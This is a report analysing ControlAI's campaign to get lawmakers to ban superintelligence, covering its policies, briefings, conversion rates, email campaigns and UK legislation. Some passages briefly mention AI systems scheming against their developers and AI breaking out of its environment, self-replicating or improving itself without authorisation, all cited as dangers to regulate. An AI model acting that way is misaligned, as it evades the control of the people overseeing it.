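# ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan: Lobbying Lawmakers to Ban Superintelligence

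## What the plan proposes and why

In March 2025, ControlAI published the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), a political strategy for preventing the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI is a non-profit with campaigners in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany. Under the plan, campaigners first write policies that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. They then explain the danger to everyone involved in the democratic process, from members of parliament to civil servants and journalists, and ask each person to take a public position. ControlAI defines superintelligence (ASI) as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its staff believe that nobody knows how to control such a system, that building one could end in human extinction, and that it should be banned, first in national law and then by treaty.

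### From short campaigns to one demand

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 and is its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, it is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category that allows non-profits to lobby. Several of the people behind it come from Conjecture, a company that trains its own language models. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 to work on how to control advanced AI, according to the company's *Our Story*. Miotti was its head of strategy and governance, according to a draft Wikipedia article. Leahy is now ControlAI's US director, and Alfour says he originated the Direct Institutional Plan.

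ControlAI's early work covered more than superintelligence. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House's science office, lists recommendations for the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, advocacy on the draft EU AI Act, and a campaign against deepfakes, the synthetic images and recordings that imitate real people. Alfour has since said that the organisation ran these short campaigns to start bringing in funding. Once it had raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence, he says, it began with traditional methods and struggled to tell how much it had contributed to what was happening around it. That experience helps explain why ControlAI favours countable results in the DIP.

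The DIP's policies appeared earlier in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), which proposes a response to extinction risk meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years without one country imposing it on the rest. The proposal has three phases. In the "Safety" phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions that keep anyone from developing superintelligence for two decades. The "Stability" phase adds international bodies strong enough to survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers. In the "Flourishing" phase, scientists use the time gained by the ban to learn how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The DIP is ControlAI's method for getting governments to enact the ban.

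### Two steps and four policies

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing "every relevant person in the democratic process" and convincing each to take a stance. Anyone may carry out the plan without ControlAI's permission or help. Before publishing the plan, ControlAI tried the method on UK lawmakers for just under three months. By its own count, more than 20 came out in support, over a third of those it had briefed.

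ControlAI wants each country to adopt four policies at once, without waiting for the others:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence;
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities and precursors, with automated AI research and hacking as the examples;
- a duty on companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
- a licensing system for advanced AI development.

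The word "deliberately" leaves a gap in the ban. A company could train an ever more general system, deny that it intends to build superintelligence, and still build it. The prohibition on precursors addresses this by restricting what systems can do before they reach superintelligence. ControlAI's submission to the White House, dated the same month as the DIP, specifies that no AI may break out of its designated environment, replicate without authorisation, or improve or develop other AI systems. These prohibitions would apply even to developers too small to need a licence.

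The submission describes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations of a training run), and would have to file plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud providers and data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers. A data centre at that limit would have to run continuously for about three years to reach the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover facilities well below the size needed to train a frontier model alone. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence, and would have to declare what they are using the model for. An independent regulator would issue all three licences, and its expert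 board could order a dangerous model shut down.

The plan would allow "narrow" or "tool" AI, which ControlAI considers powerful enough for cancer research, economic growth and national security. It would ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. ControlAI argues that companies intend to hand AI research over to such systems, and that no company or country will control what happens afterward. It therefore wants the ban to begin well below superintelligence, an intellect greater than all of humanity's.

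### Four tests for a plan

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* names four properties that an effective plan must have, and each doubles as a complaint about somebody else's plan.

A *strategic* plan would solve the whole problem if carried out in full. ControlAI argues that the work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, fails this standard because a company could ignore METR's report even if the tests were perfect. A *public* plan is open about both the strategy and the beliefs behind it. ControlAI thinks many insiders have discussed extinction among themselves but played it down to governments. A *scalable* plan keeps improving with more people and money. There are few influential posts in companies and ministries, but there is always another lawmaker, agency or country to approach. A *democratic* plan works through elected institutions instead of concentrating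 decisions in a small circle of trusted people.

The strategic test concerns what would follow if the plan succeeded, so a plan whose final step is a worldwide ban passes by definition. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the odds of success at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with something like $500 million. These estimates are rough and personal, but candid, and they leave plenty of room for work, such as testing, that only raises someone else's chances of success. ControlAI calls even basic evaluations astonishingly unreliable, yet its policies would make companies prove that a system will not use forbidden capabilities. Without better tests, no general-purpose system could meet that standard, so the requirement would in effect halt their development.

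### From a briefing to a treaty

The plan's route from a meeting in a lawmaker's office to an enforced treaty has six steps, the first of which is making lawmakers aware of extinction risk from AI. Miotti and colleagues call awareness the primary bottleneck. They report that in more than 300 meetings, most lawmakers had never had anyone explain the risk to them, and most had not heard of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which leading scientists and company heads called reducing it a global priority. Miotti and colleagues blame experts for softening in public what they say in private.

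This link assumes that politicians hold back because they are uninformed. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* disputed that by distinguishing "mistake theory", in which bad policy comes from error and information cures it, from "conflict theory", in which it comes from opposed interests and information changes little. ControlAI answers that extinction kills everyone, whatever their party or wealth, so almost nobody has a reason to fight for the other side. That is true of extinction itself, but a company weighs a disputed chance of catastrophe against profits it can already see. The Future of Life Institute's interview with Miotti, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, covers industry lobbying and comparisons with tobacco, which took decades to regulate even though smokers did not want to die.

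The next step is to build common knowledge, which means that people know something and also know that others know it. A lawmaker who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric. Each colleague who speaks up reduces that risk, so campaigners end every briefing by asking for a public stance. This approach relies on small commitments growing into large ones. In the UK, the statement that lawmakers sign calls for binding regulation but not a ban, so signatories have not yet agreed to the plan's final goal.

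Public stances then have to move governments, because ministers and officials negotiate treaties and legislators mostly do not. Miotti and colleagues argue that ministers and officials take their cues from colleagues, news, polls, parliament and family, and will ignore a demand that comes from one small faction, so awareness must be pervasive. It must also be specifically about extinction, since people with only a vague dislike of AI will settle for half-measures. For that reason, ControlAI no longer campaigns on other AI harms. This step depends on pressure that is both very broad and very precise, which growing movements usually find hard to combine.

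The next step is national laws, passed before any treaty exists. The plan therefore depends on some country making sacrifices before its rivals do. Miotti and colleagues openly acknowledge that this country would make much slower progress in general-purpose AI and forgo economic and military advantages. A country with no frontier laboratories would give up little by passing such a law, but the law would prevent very little. A law would matter most in the United States, which would also give up the most.

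The countries that have legislated then form a coalition. ControlAI (2026) wants a critical mass of states that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. It concentrates on the G7 because those are the most powerful countries it is confident of influencing democratically. The G7 does not include China. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This argument persuades only governments that believe the danger is real. A government that puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and expects a decisive military lead will reach a different conclusion. ControlAI expects to need costly inducements and penalties for holdouts.

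Finally, the plan proposes enforcement through inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring, like those states use against nuclear proliferation. This assumes that states can detect the forbidden activity. Better algorithms are easy to hide, unlike large data centres. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* called this its primary weakness, saying that monitoring big facilities does little to stop progress in the methods that run inside them.

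### Why Alfour thinks persuasion is easy

Alfour describes the campaign's daily work as a pipeline of attention, information, persuasion and action. The campaign seeks attention through advertisements to the public and cold emails to politicians. It informs the public through written material and politicians through in-person briefings. Persuasion means getting people to care, and action means getting them to do something about it.

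ControlAI has focused mostly on attention and information and is now moving on to action. It deliberately skips persuasion, which Alfour considers the easiest step because people already care whether they and everyone else stay alive but haven't heard that serious experts think this is in doubt. He says that policy specialists warned him off the subject as too far outside the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can take without seeming extreme, and that lawmakers' responses proved them wrong. Action is harder because a representative can do little alone and campaigners have to find something suitable for each one to do.

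By ControlAI's figures, about half of the UK lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign, which favors Alfour's view and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the subject repels politicians. But signing requires little commitment, and the lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open than those who never reply. The same document maintains that countries will not make the real sacrifices a ban requires without "genuine understanding and conviction". Most people would say that persuasion means producing conviction of that strength. Alfour may well be right that one honest conversation is enough to make a lawmaker worry, but it may still be harder to persuade that lawmaker to vote against an industry and a source of national power.

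### The precursor ban and existing AI

When ControlAI published the DIP, a prohibition on AI that automates AI research was aimed mostly at the future, but some of this automation is already happening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes frontier companies whose systems increasingly automate parts of their own development. In recursive self-improvement, an AI builds a better AI, which then builds a better one still. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks this loop may be close and wants laboratories, including itself, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown.

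Del Schlangen turned this into an objection in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. He was criticizing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced that September, but his argument also applies to the DIP. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack. Schlangen points out that the sponsors themselves, in their press release, attribute both abilities to today's models. He also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but automating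 research is enough by itself, so if the sponsors' description is right, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than ControlAI does. Its definition includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

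Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* raises another objection to the concept of recursive improvement. It argues that programs that write better programs are nothing new, and that programmers have used them since the first high-level languages, such as Fortran. If that counts as recursive improvement, a ban on it would cover almost seventy years of ordinary software.

Supporters of a ban have a good answer to the Fortran point. The rule in *A Narrow Path* against AIs improving other AIs applies only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, so it does not cover compilers, which people write. When the authors offered this definition to show that the rule was not onerous, a reader pointed out that it does cover ChatGPT, because its weights, like those of nearly every useful AI system today, come from mathematical optimisation.

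The better reply accepts the reach of the ban and defends it. *Why a research ban?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train language models on specialised commercial hardware. Another such breakthrough could make powerful AI possible on consumer machines. Enforcement would then have to be far more intrusive, and it would fail sooner. On this view, research into more efficient algorithms is itself the danger, so a machine that does such research quickly has the weakest case for an exemption. The page adds that this is very bad news and an unwelcome conclusion.

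That position is consistent, and it answers Schlangen's objection more directly than any redefinition could. It also makes it harder to win support for the plan. ControlAI told the White House that America could keep a wide range of powerful AI while giving up the dangerous kind, but the general-purpose systems that companies already rely on now show the abilities the plan would forbid. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract Republican votes. Its drafters would still have to decide whether a model that already does part of a laboratory's research would be legal.

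## How citizens and campaign staff approach lawmakers

According to ControlAI's *How to Help*, a citizen carries out the DIP by looking up their representative, emailing them about the risk from superintelligence, proposing policies from ControlAI's brief and asking the government to put them into law. In Britain, a web form finds the sender's MP and sends the email, which ControlAI says takes less than a minute. Americans can use a form to write to their senators, and people elsewhere can copy a template. Anyone in the United States who has contacted more than five officials can arrange a call with ControlAI for advice, and can put it in touch with any official who wants to take the policies further.

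ControlAI's *Write to your representative* provides a short, polite template. The sender says that the heads of leading AI companies and top experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as proof. The sender acknowledges that advanced AI could bring great benefits, but is alarmed that several of the largest companies are trying to build superintelligence despite the warnings. The sender asks the lawmaker to publicly call for new laws against the threat, and asks that the legislature help form a coalition to ban superintelligence. The letter ends with an offer to provide more information and the sender's name and constituency.

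This letter names no bill or vote, so a lawmaker who agrees with it still has to work out what to do next. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on messaging campaigns, notes that ControlAI's American form letter also names neither. Senders can improve on the template. PauseAI, an allied campaign group, offers a similar tool called *Email Builder*, with tips that suggest reading up on the recipient's work, explaining why you care, and mentioning something recent. The effort is probably worthwhile. When the Congressional Management Foundation asked senior congressional staff what influenced their offices, they ranked personal messages above lobbyists and lobbyists above form letters, although most gave even form letters some weight. In-person visits ranked above any message. Staff have an obvious reason to flatter constituents in such a survey, but less reason to favor one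 kind of letter over another.

Most first emails get no answer. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez (2025), who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, advises campaigners not to read silence as refusal. She thinks success often depends on being at the top of a crowded inbox at the right moment. She says she has followed up relentlessly without making anyone angry, and some lawmakers have thanked her for it.

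### Preparing volunteers for a meeting

ControlAI and its allies help citizens who want to do more than write. ControlAI runs Citizens Chapters, local groups where supporters meet and campaign together. According to Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team*, that organisation began in 2025, when a small group answered a call from Leahy and Alfour to set up a citizens' movement for laws on existential risk from AI. The two men thought legislators needed to hear from ordinary people as well as technical experts. By Torchbearer's own count, its members have contacted hundreds of lawmakers in several countries and held dozens of in-person meetings.

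Torchbearer also trains volunteers with no advocacy experience to carry out the DIP. This matters because ControlAI's own staff produced most of the results so far, so nobody can tell how much is due to the method and how much to the staff's skill. lgonza (2026) acknowledges this in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* and promises a later assessment of the training. Two Torchbearer members wrote the post. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on the draft.

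A volunteer who gets a meeting in Washington can print a guide. Torres (2026), in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, provides a four-page document to leave with the office and a one-page crib for the visitor. Torres, in *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, divides half an hour into two minutes of thanks and introductions, five on who is worried, seven on how AI works and why companies are racing, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and requests. The visitor asks for three things:

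- briefings for the lawmaker, including a classified one from the US intelligence director's office and a policy one from ControlAI;
- a prohibition on superintelligence under existing national-security powers;
- an international treaty, with an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would use the chip supply chain for enforcement.

The guide attributes its lessons to more than 140 "congressional" briefings, but those briefings took place in the UK, with British parliamentarians and their staff. García Martínez thinks lawmakers valued her briefings partly because they had so few staff to research the subject, and a member of the US House can employ several times as many people as an MP. The guide also wrongly tells volunteers that experts' estimates of the risk range from 10% to 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%". Many AI researchers give lower figures and some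 dismiss the danger altogether, as a congressional aide could quickly discover. A volunteer would do better to say that many serious experts think the risk is far too high.

### Inside a staff briefing

García Martínez began meeting parliamentarians in September 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. At first she looked for members interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to lawmakers without an introduction, offering a 45-minute briefing, and more accepted than she had expected. MPs typically have three to five staff, many busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot. At the end of a meeting she asks which colleagues might also be interested.

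García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. More than half of the sample therefore had no vote in the House of Commons.

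She opens with the 2023 statement and its list of signatories rather than simply asserting that AI could cause extinction. A listener would ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly alone. She explains who the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers sometimes remark on seeing Bill Gates on the list. She then says that she, too, wondered why the people building this technology would sign such a warning, and begins explaining how it works.

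She starts her explanation with the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from data, and its developers cannot easily find out why it behaves as it does. She adds that companies are building agents that act with little supervision, and describes experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers' intentions. She leaves out most technical detail because a lawmaker who signs must be able to explain the decision to colleagues and voters. She also brings newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll run with ControlAI in which 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

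She applies the same principle when she compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge will carry several times its expected load, drug companies must complete trials before selling a medicine, and regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. If AI is comparably dangerous, she argues, its developers should meet comparable standards. The analogy is easy to grasp, but it makes a stronger case for licensing than for a ban, because regulators in all three industries approve products that pass. To support a ban on these grounds, a lawmaker must also accept that no developer can currently show that superintelligence would be safe.

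Lawmakers raise some objections repeatedly. A few suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, though sincere people can still be mistaken. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm.

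Others are defeatist and ask how governments could manage something this powerful if they cannot even get videos of suicides off the internet. She answers that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments must act first. But this does not resolve the doubt about the state's competence, because acting earlier does not make a state more competent. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She has found that real examples of alarming AI behaviour help somewhat with that attitude. In her 2026 report, she also credits sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development with making parliamentarians more receptive.

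She had expected to need different conversations for different parties, but found that a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or earlier work on environmental problems, mattered more. She gives every party the same message, partly because campaigners who change their story for each audience eventually lose everyone's trust. For the same reason, she tells campaigners to admit when a question is outside their expertise.

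Halfway through one of García Martínez's explanations, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what lawmakers could do about it, saying that going home "very aware" would solve nothing. She now mentions possible next steps much earlier. The simplest is to support ControlAI's campaign statement. Lawmakers who want to do more can put questions to ministers, speak in debates or write articles. They can also introduce a bill that ControlAI drafted with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented to the Prime Minister's office.

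### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The UK version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* restates the experts' 2023 warning about extinction. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and the economy, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

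The statement commits a signatory to fairly little if read literally. A lawmaker can sign without believing that AI might kill everyone, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. The claim about security is stronger, and signatories make it in their own name. But they do not ask for a ban, endorse any bill or promise a vote. They demand only that the government do what it has already said it will do, which even a loyal member of the governing party can support.

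Signing still carries some political risk, because ControlAI publishes supporters' names and many of their photographs beside a text about human extinction. When García Martínez's team first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. She treats a signature as the start of a longer conversation in which she can argue for prohibition, and she reports that a growing number of parliamentarians now openly call for it.

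Elsewhere, ControlAI asks for more at the outset. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, although a sentence apparently copied from the Canadian campaign names Canada as the country that should negotiate it. A German signature is therefore stronger evidence of support for a ban than a British one, and adding German and British signatures together would be misleading.

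### From one in three to almost half

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. A year later, lgonza put the conversion rate at 48.5%. That figure excludes lawmakers who already supported the campaign before their meeting, and anyone who signed by email or just before the briefing began. The exclusions are sensible, because counting people who had already decided would overstate the effect of the briefings.

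Both rates are cumulative, so the increase is larger than it looks. One-third of 70 briefings is about 23 supporters, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78. If the two rates are comparable, roughly 55 of the next 90 briefings produced a supporter, or about 60%. This is a rough estimate, because some of those supporters may have heard the case before May 2025 and taken months to decide. García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, who could see that people they trusted had already signed. Practice must have improved the pitch as well.

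By the same arithmetic, about 45 of the 125 supporters ControlAI had counted by May 2026 probably signed without a briefing changing their minds. This is good evidence that support spreads between colleagues, as the plan predicts. It may also mean that they signed without hearing the full explanation, and so perhaps without the conviction the plan requires.

These rates don't measure how persuasive a briefing would be to an average lawmaker, because lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open than the rest, and those introduced through a friend are probably even more so. Britain's four legislatures have roughly 1,700 members, and García Martínez had personally briefed 126 parliamentarians by February 2026. The remaining members will be a harder test of the briefings, and the conversion rate could well fall.

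A controlled experiment would help show whether ControlAI's lobbying changes lawmakers' positions. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes the closest existing ones, which involved three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. The four field experiments found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. Those lobbyists met legislators only once or twice, whereas ControlAI returns for further meetings and raises a subject that most of its audience has never considered. New information should matter more to people who start with none. Even so, the null result is a reason to be cautious about a high success rate measured without a control group.

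### Whether messages from constituents work

ControlAI (2026) reported that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages by January 2026, about five each. By June the total had passed 195,000 messages, according to ControlAI. These figures show how many people were willing to fill in a form, but they are little evidence of what lawmakers did in response.

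Britain offers a better measure of the emails' effect. Subscribers there have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone led 5 to 10 parliamentarians to support the statement. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each supporter, compared with about two briefings for each supporter. But at a minute per email, volunteers can send 2,000 in about 33 hours, and ControlAI's staff spend almost no time on them. García Martínez also thinks that constituents' emails made MPs more interested in meeting her. If so, the emails contributed to the briefings' success, though nobody has measured how much.

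Experiments elsewhere have found much larger effects. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) describes one in New Hampshire, in which randomly chosen state legislators received about three emails each in support of a bill. They were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for it than legislators who received none.

Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran a similar test in Michigan in 2011 with a coalition that wanted every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill and put those who agreed through to their legislator. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and the larger targets worked no better than 22.

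Spread evenly over the 650 MPs, Britain's 10,000 emails come to about 15 each, well within the range that worked in New Hampshire and Michigan. Yet 5 to 10 new supporters is at most 1.5% of MPs. This is most likely because the requests were different. Legislators in the two states had to vote on a particular bill, and a few calls could sway someone with no strong opinion. An MP who gets an email about superintelligence faces no such deadline and can do nothing. Constituencies are also far larger. A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three emails there are equivalent to dozens in Britain and hundreds in a US House district.

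Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, warned that the Michigan result might not carry over to well-known or partisan issues. Anti-bullying laws got little press coverage, and the parties had no fixed positions on them. Superintelligence was similar when ControlAI began, which may have made early messages unusually valuable. But the campaign is meant to make the subject well known, and García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 American elections. As the issue becomes more prominent, these experiments become a weaker guide to ControlAI's chances.

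The number of messages may not make up the difference. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that leading theories of lobbying assume legislators learn something from how much effort a message took, so they learn less from a one-minute form than from a letter someone spent an evening on. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million personally written messages, though this figure is speculative because it is extrapolated from two bills in two states. By that estimate, even if all 195,000 of ControlAI's messages had been personal letters about a single congressional vote, they would have had about a 9% chance of changing the result.

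Messages would probably do more good if ControlAI saved them for particular votes. American supporters have been able to cite the Sanders and Casar bill since September 2026. The campaign could randomly choose which members of Congress to target first, then compare how many of them backed the bill with how many of the others did. This would test the messages' effect far better than counting emails.

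## What the campaign has achieved in legislatures

ControlAI has won most of its support in Britain, where about 20 lawmakers backed it during the trial in early 2025. By its own count, it had more than 100 supporters by December 2025. On 5 May 2026 the total was 125, according to lgonza, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 of the Westminster supporters were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the Lords. The names are published, so anyone can check the count.

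In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, on extinction risk from AI and on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour credits both to the campaign. On 8 January a peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These demands go well beyond the campaign statement, which asks only for binding regulation. But the same peer said that a book had started their lifelong interest in AI, so ControlAI did not have to persuade everyone who spoke.

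### The "kill switch" amendment

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would have let the government give a minister power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Computer Weekly and others called this a "kill switch".

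The full text of NC12 appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. After giving the order, the minister would have seven days to report to Parliament. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. NC12 would not have stopped anyone from developing superintelligence.

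ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the clause defines superintelligence and could have been the first law to do so. This is a generous reading, because the supposed definition appears in a list of topics for a six-monthly government report. The report had to cover AI able to escape human oversight, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", and no offence or shutdown power depended on those words.

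MPs never voted on NC12. On 16 June the Commons grouped it with dozens of other amendments for debate. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records votes on only three of them, which concerned digital sovereignty, hostile states and sharing data with foreign authorities. MPs rejected all three, and the bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

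In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar emergency powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 19 October the government offered its own amendment, which was meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new government clause that would allow ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. These powers are substantial but mainly investigative. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of power to halt deployment among ten gaps in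 British AI safety policy.

### Sobel's bill and the government's refusal

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would create criminal offences, punishable by large fines or prison, to enforce a ban on superintelligence in the UK. It would also restrict precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

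Its definition covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or circumvent the human authorities in charge. This suits a criminal law better than ControlAI's usual definition, since no court could determine whether a machine was more intelligent than all of humanity. But prosecutors would still have to prove that a system was capable of such damage, preferably before it caused any.

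Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower national-security measures. Lord Goldsmith, one of the letter's signatories, asked what talks the government was holding about international rules on superintelligence. In its reply, published in *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), the government described cooperation on testing and said that existing regulators should oversee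 most AI where people use it. It did not mention superintelligence. However, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to a Commons committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post propose a new law in a short speech but guarantees no time for the later stages. The Commons reserves only a few Fridays each session for private members' bills, and MPs who won places in a ballot go first. If the House does not reach a bill before the day's business ends, a single MP can stop it by shouting "object". Most such bills run out of time unless the government helps. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows an earlier example, a peer's AI bill that had its first reading in March 2025 and went no further.

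The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November. MPs almost certainly did not debate it that day, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the campaign statement, used that debate to call for binding rules and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law while the government opposes it, but it gives campaigners something specific to ask MPs to support.

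### Comparison with eight British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment of lawmakers with eight British campaigns, on subjects from climate change to Palestine. For each, they gathered the number of supporters, how long recruitment took, how many staff worked on it and how much it asked of politicians. They concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. As Torchbearer members with ties to ControlAI, they disclosed a possible conflict of interest and invited criticism.

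About three policy advisers recruited the 125 supporters in 16 months, which comes to 48 months of staff time, or about eight working days per supporter. This estimate leaves out the rest of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees, some of whom worked on the advertisements and email tools that helped the advisers. It also counts only from December 2024, three months after García Martínez began meeting parliamentarians. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be a modest amount of work for a lawmaker's public support.

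Comparing only MPs is fairest, because most of the other campaigns had no support from devolved legislatures. The yearly rates below are calculated from lgonza's figures.

| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff | What MPs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 | Signed a statement calling for binding AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 | Backed a particular climate and nature bill |
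| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | about 87 | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 | Signed a motion for a climate law |

lgonza considers Zero Hour the closest match to ControlAI. Counting peers and devolved legislators, ControlAI recruited about twice as fast, but the two campaigns recruited MPs at the same rate. Zero Hour also spent between 6 and 11 days of parliamentary staff time per supporter, so ControlAI's eight days were about average. And Zero Hour asked for more, because its supporters endorsed a particular bill. In ControlAI's favour, Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency and could draw on more than 75,000 registered supporters. ControlAI matched its pace on a subject that few politicians had heard of, which is impressive, though less so than the original claim.

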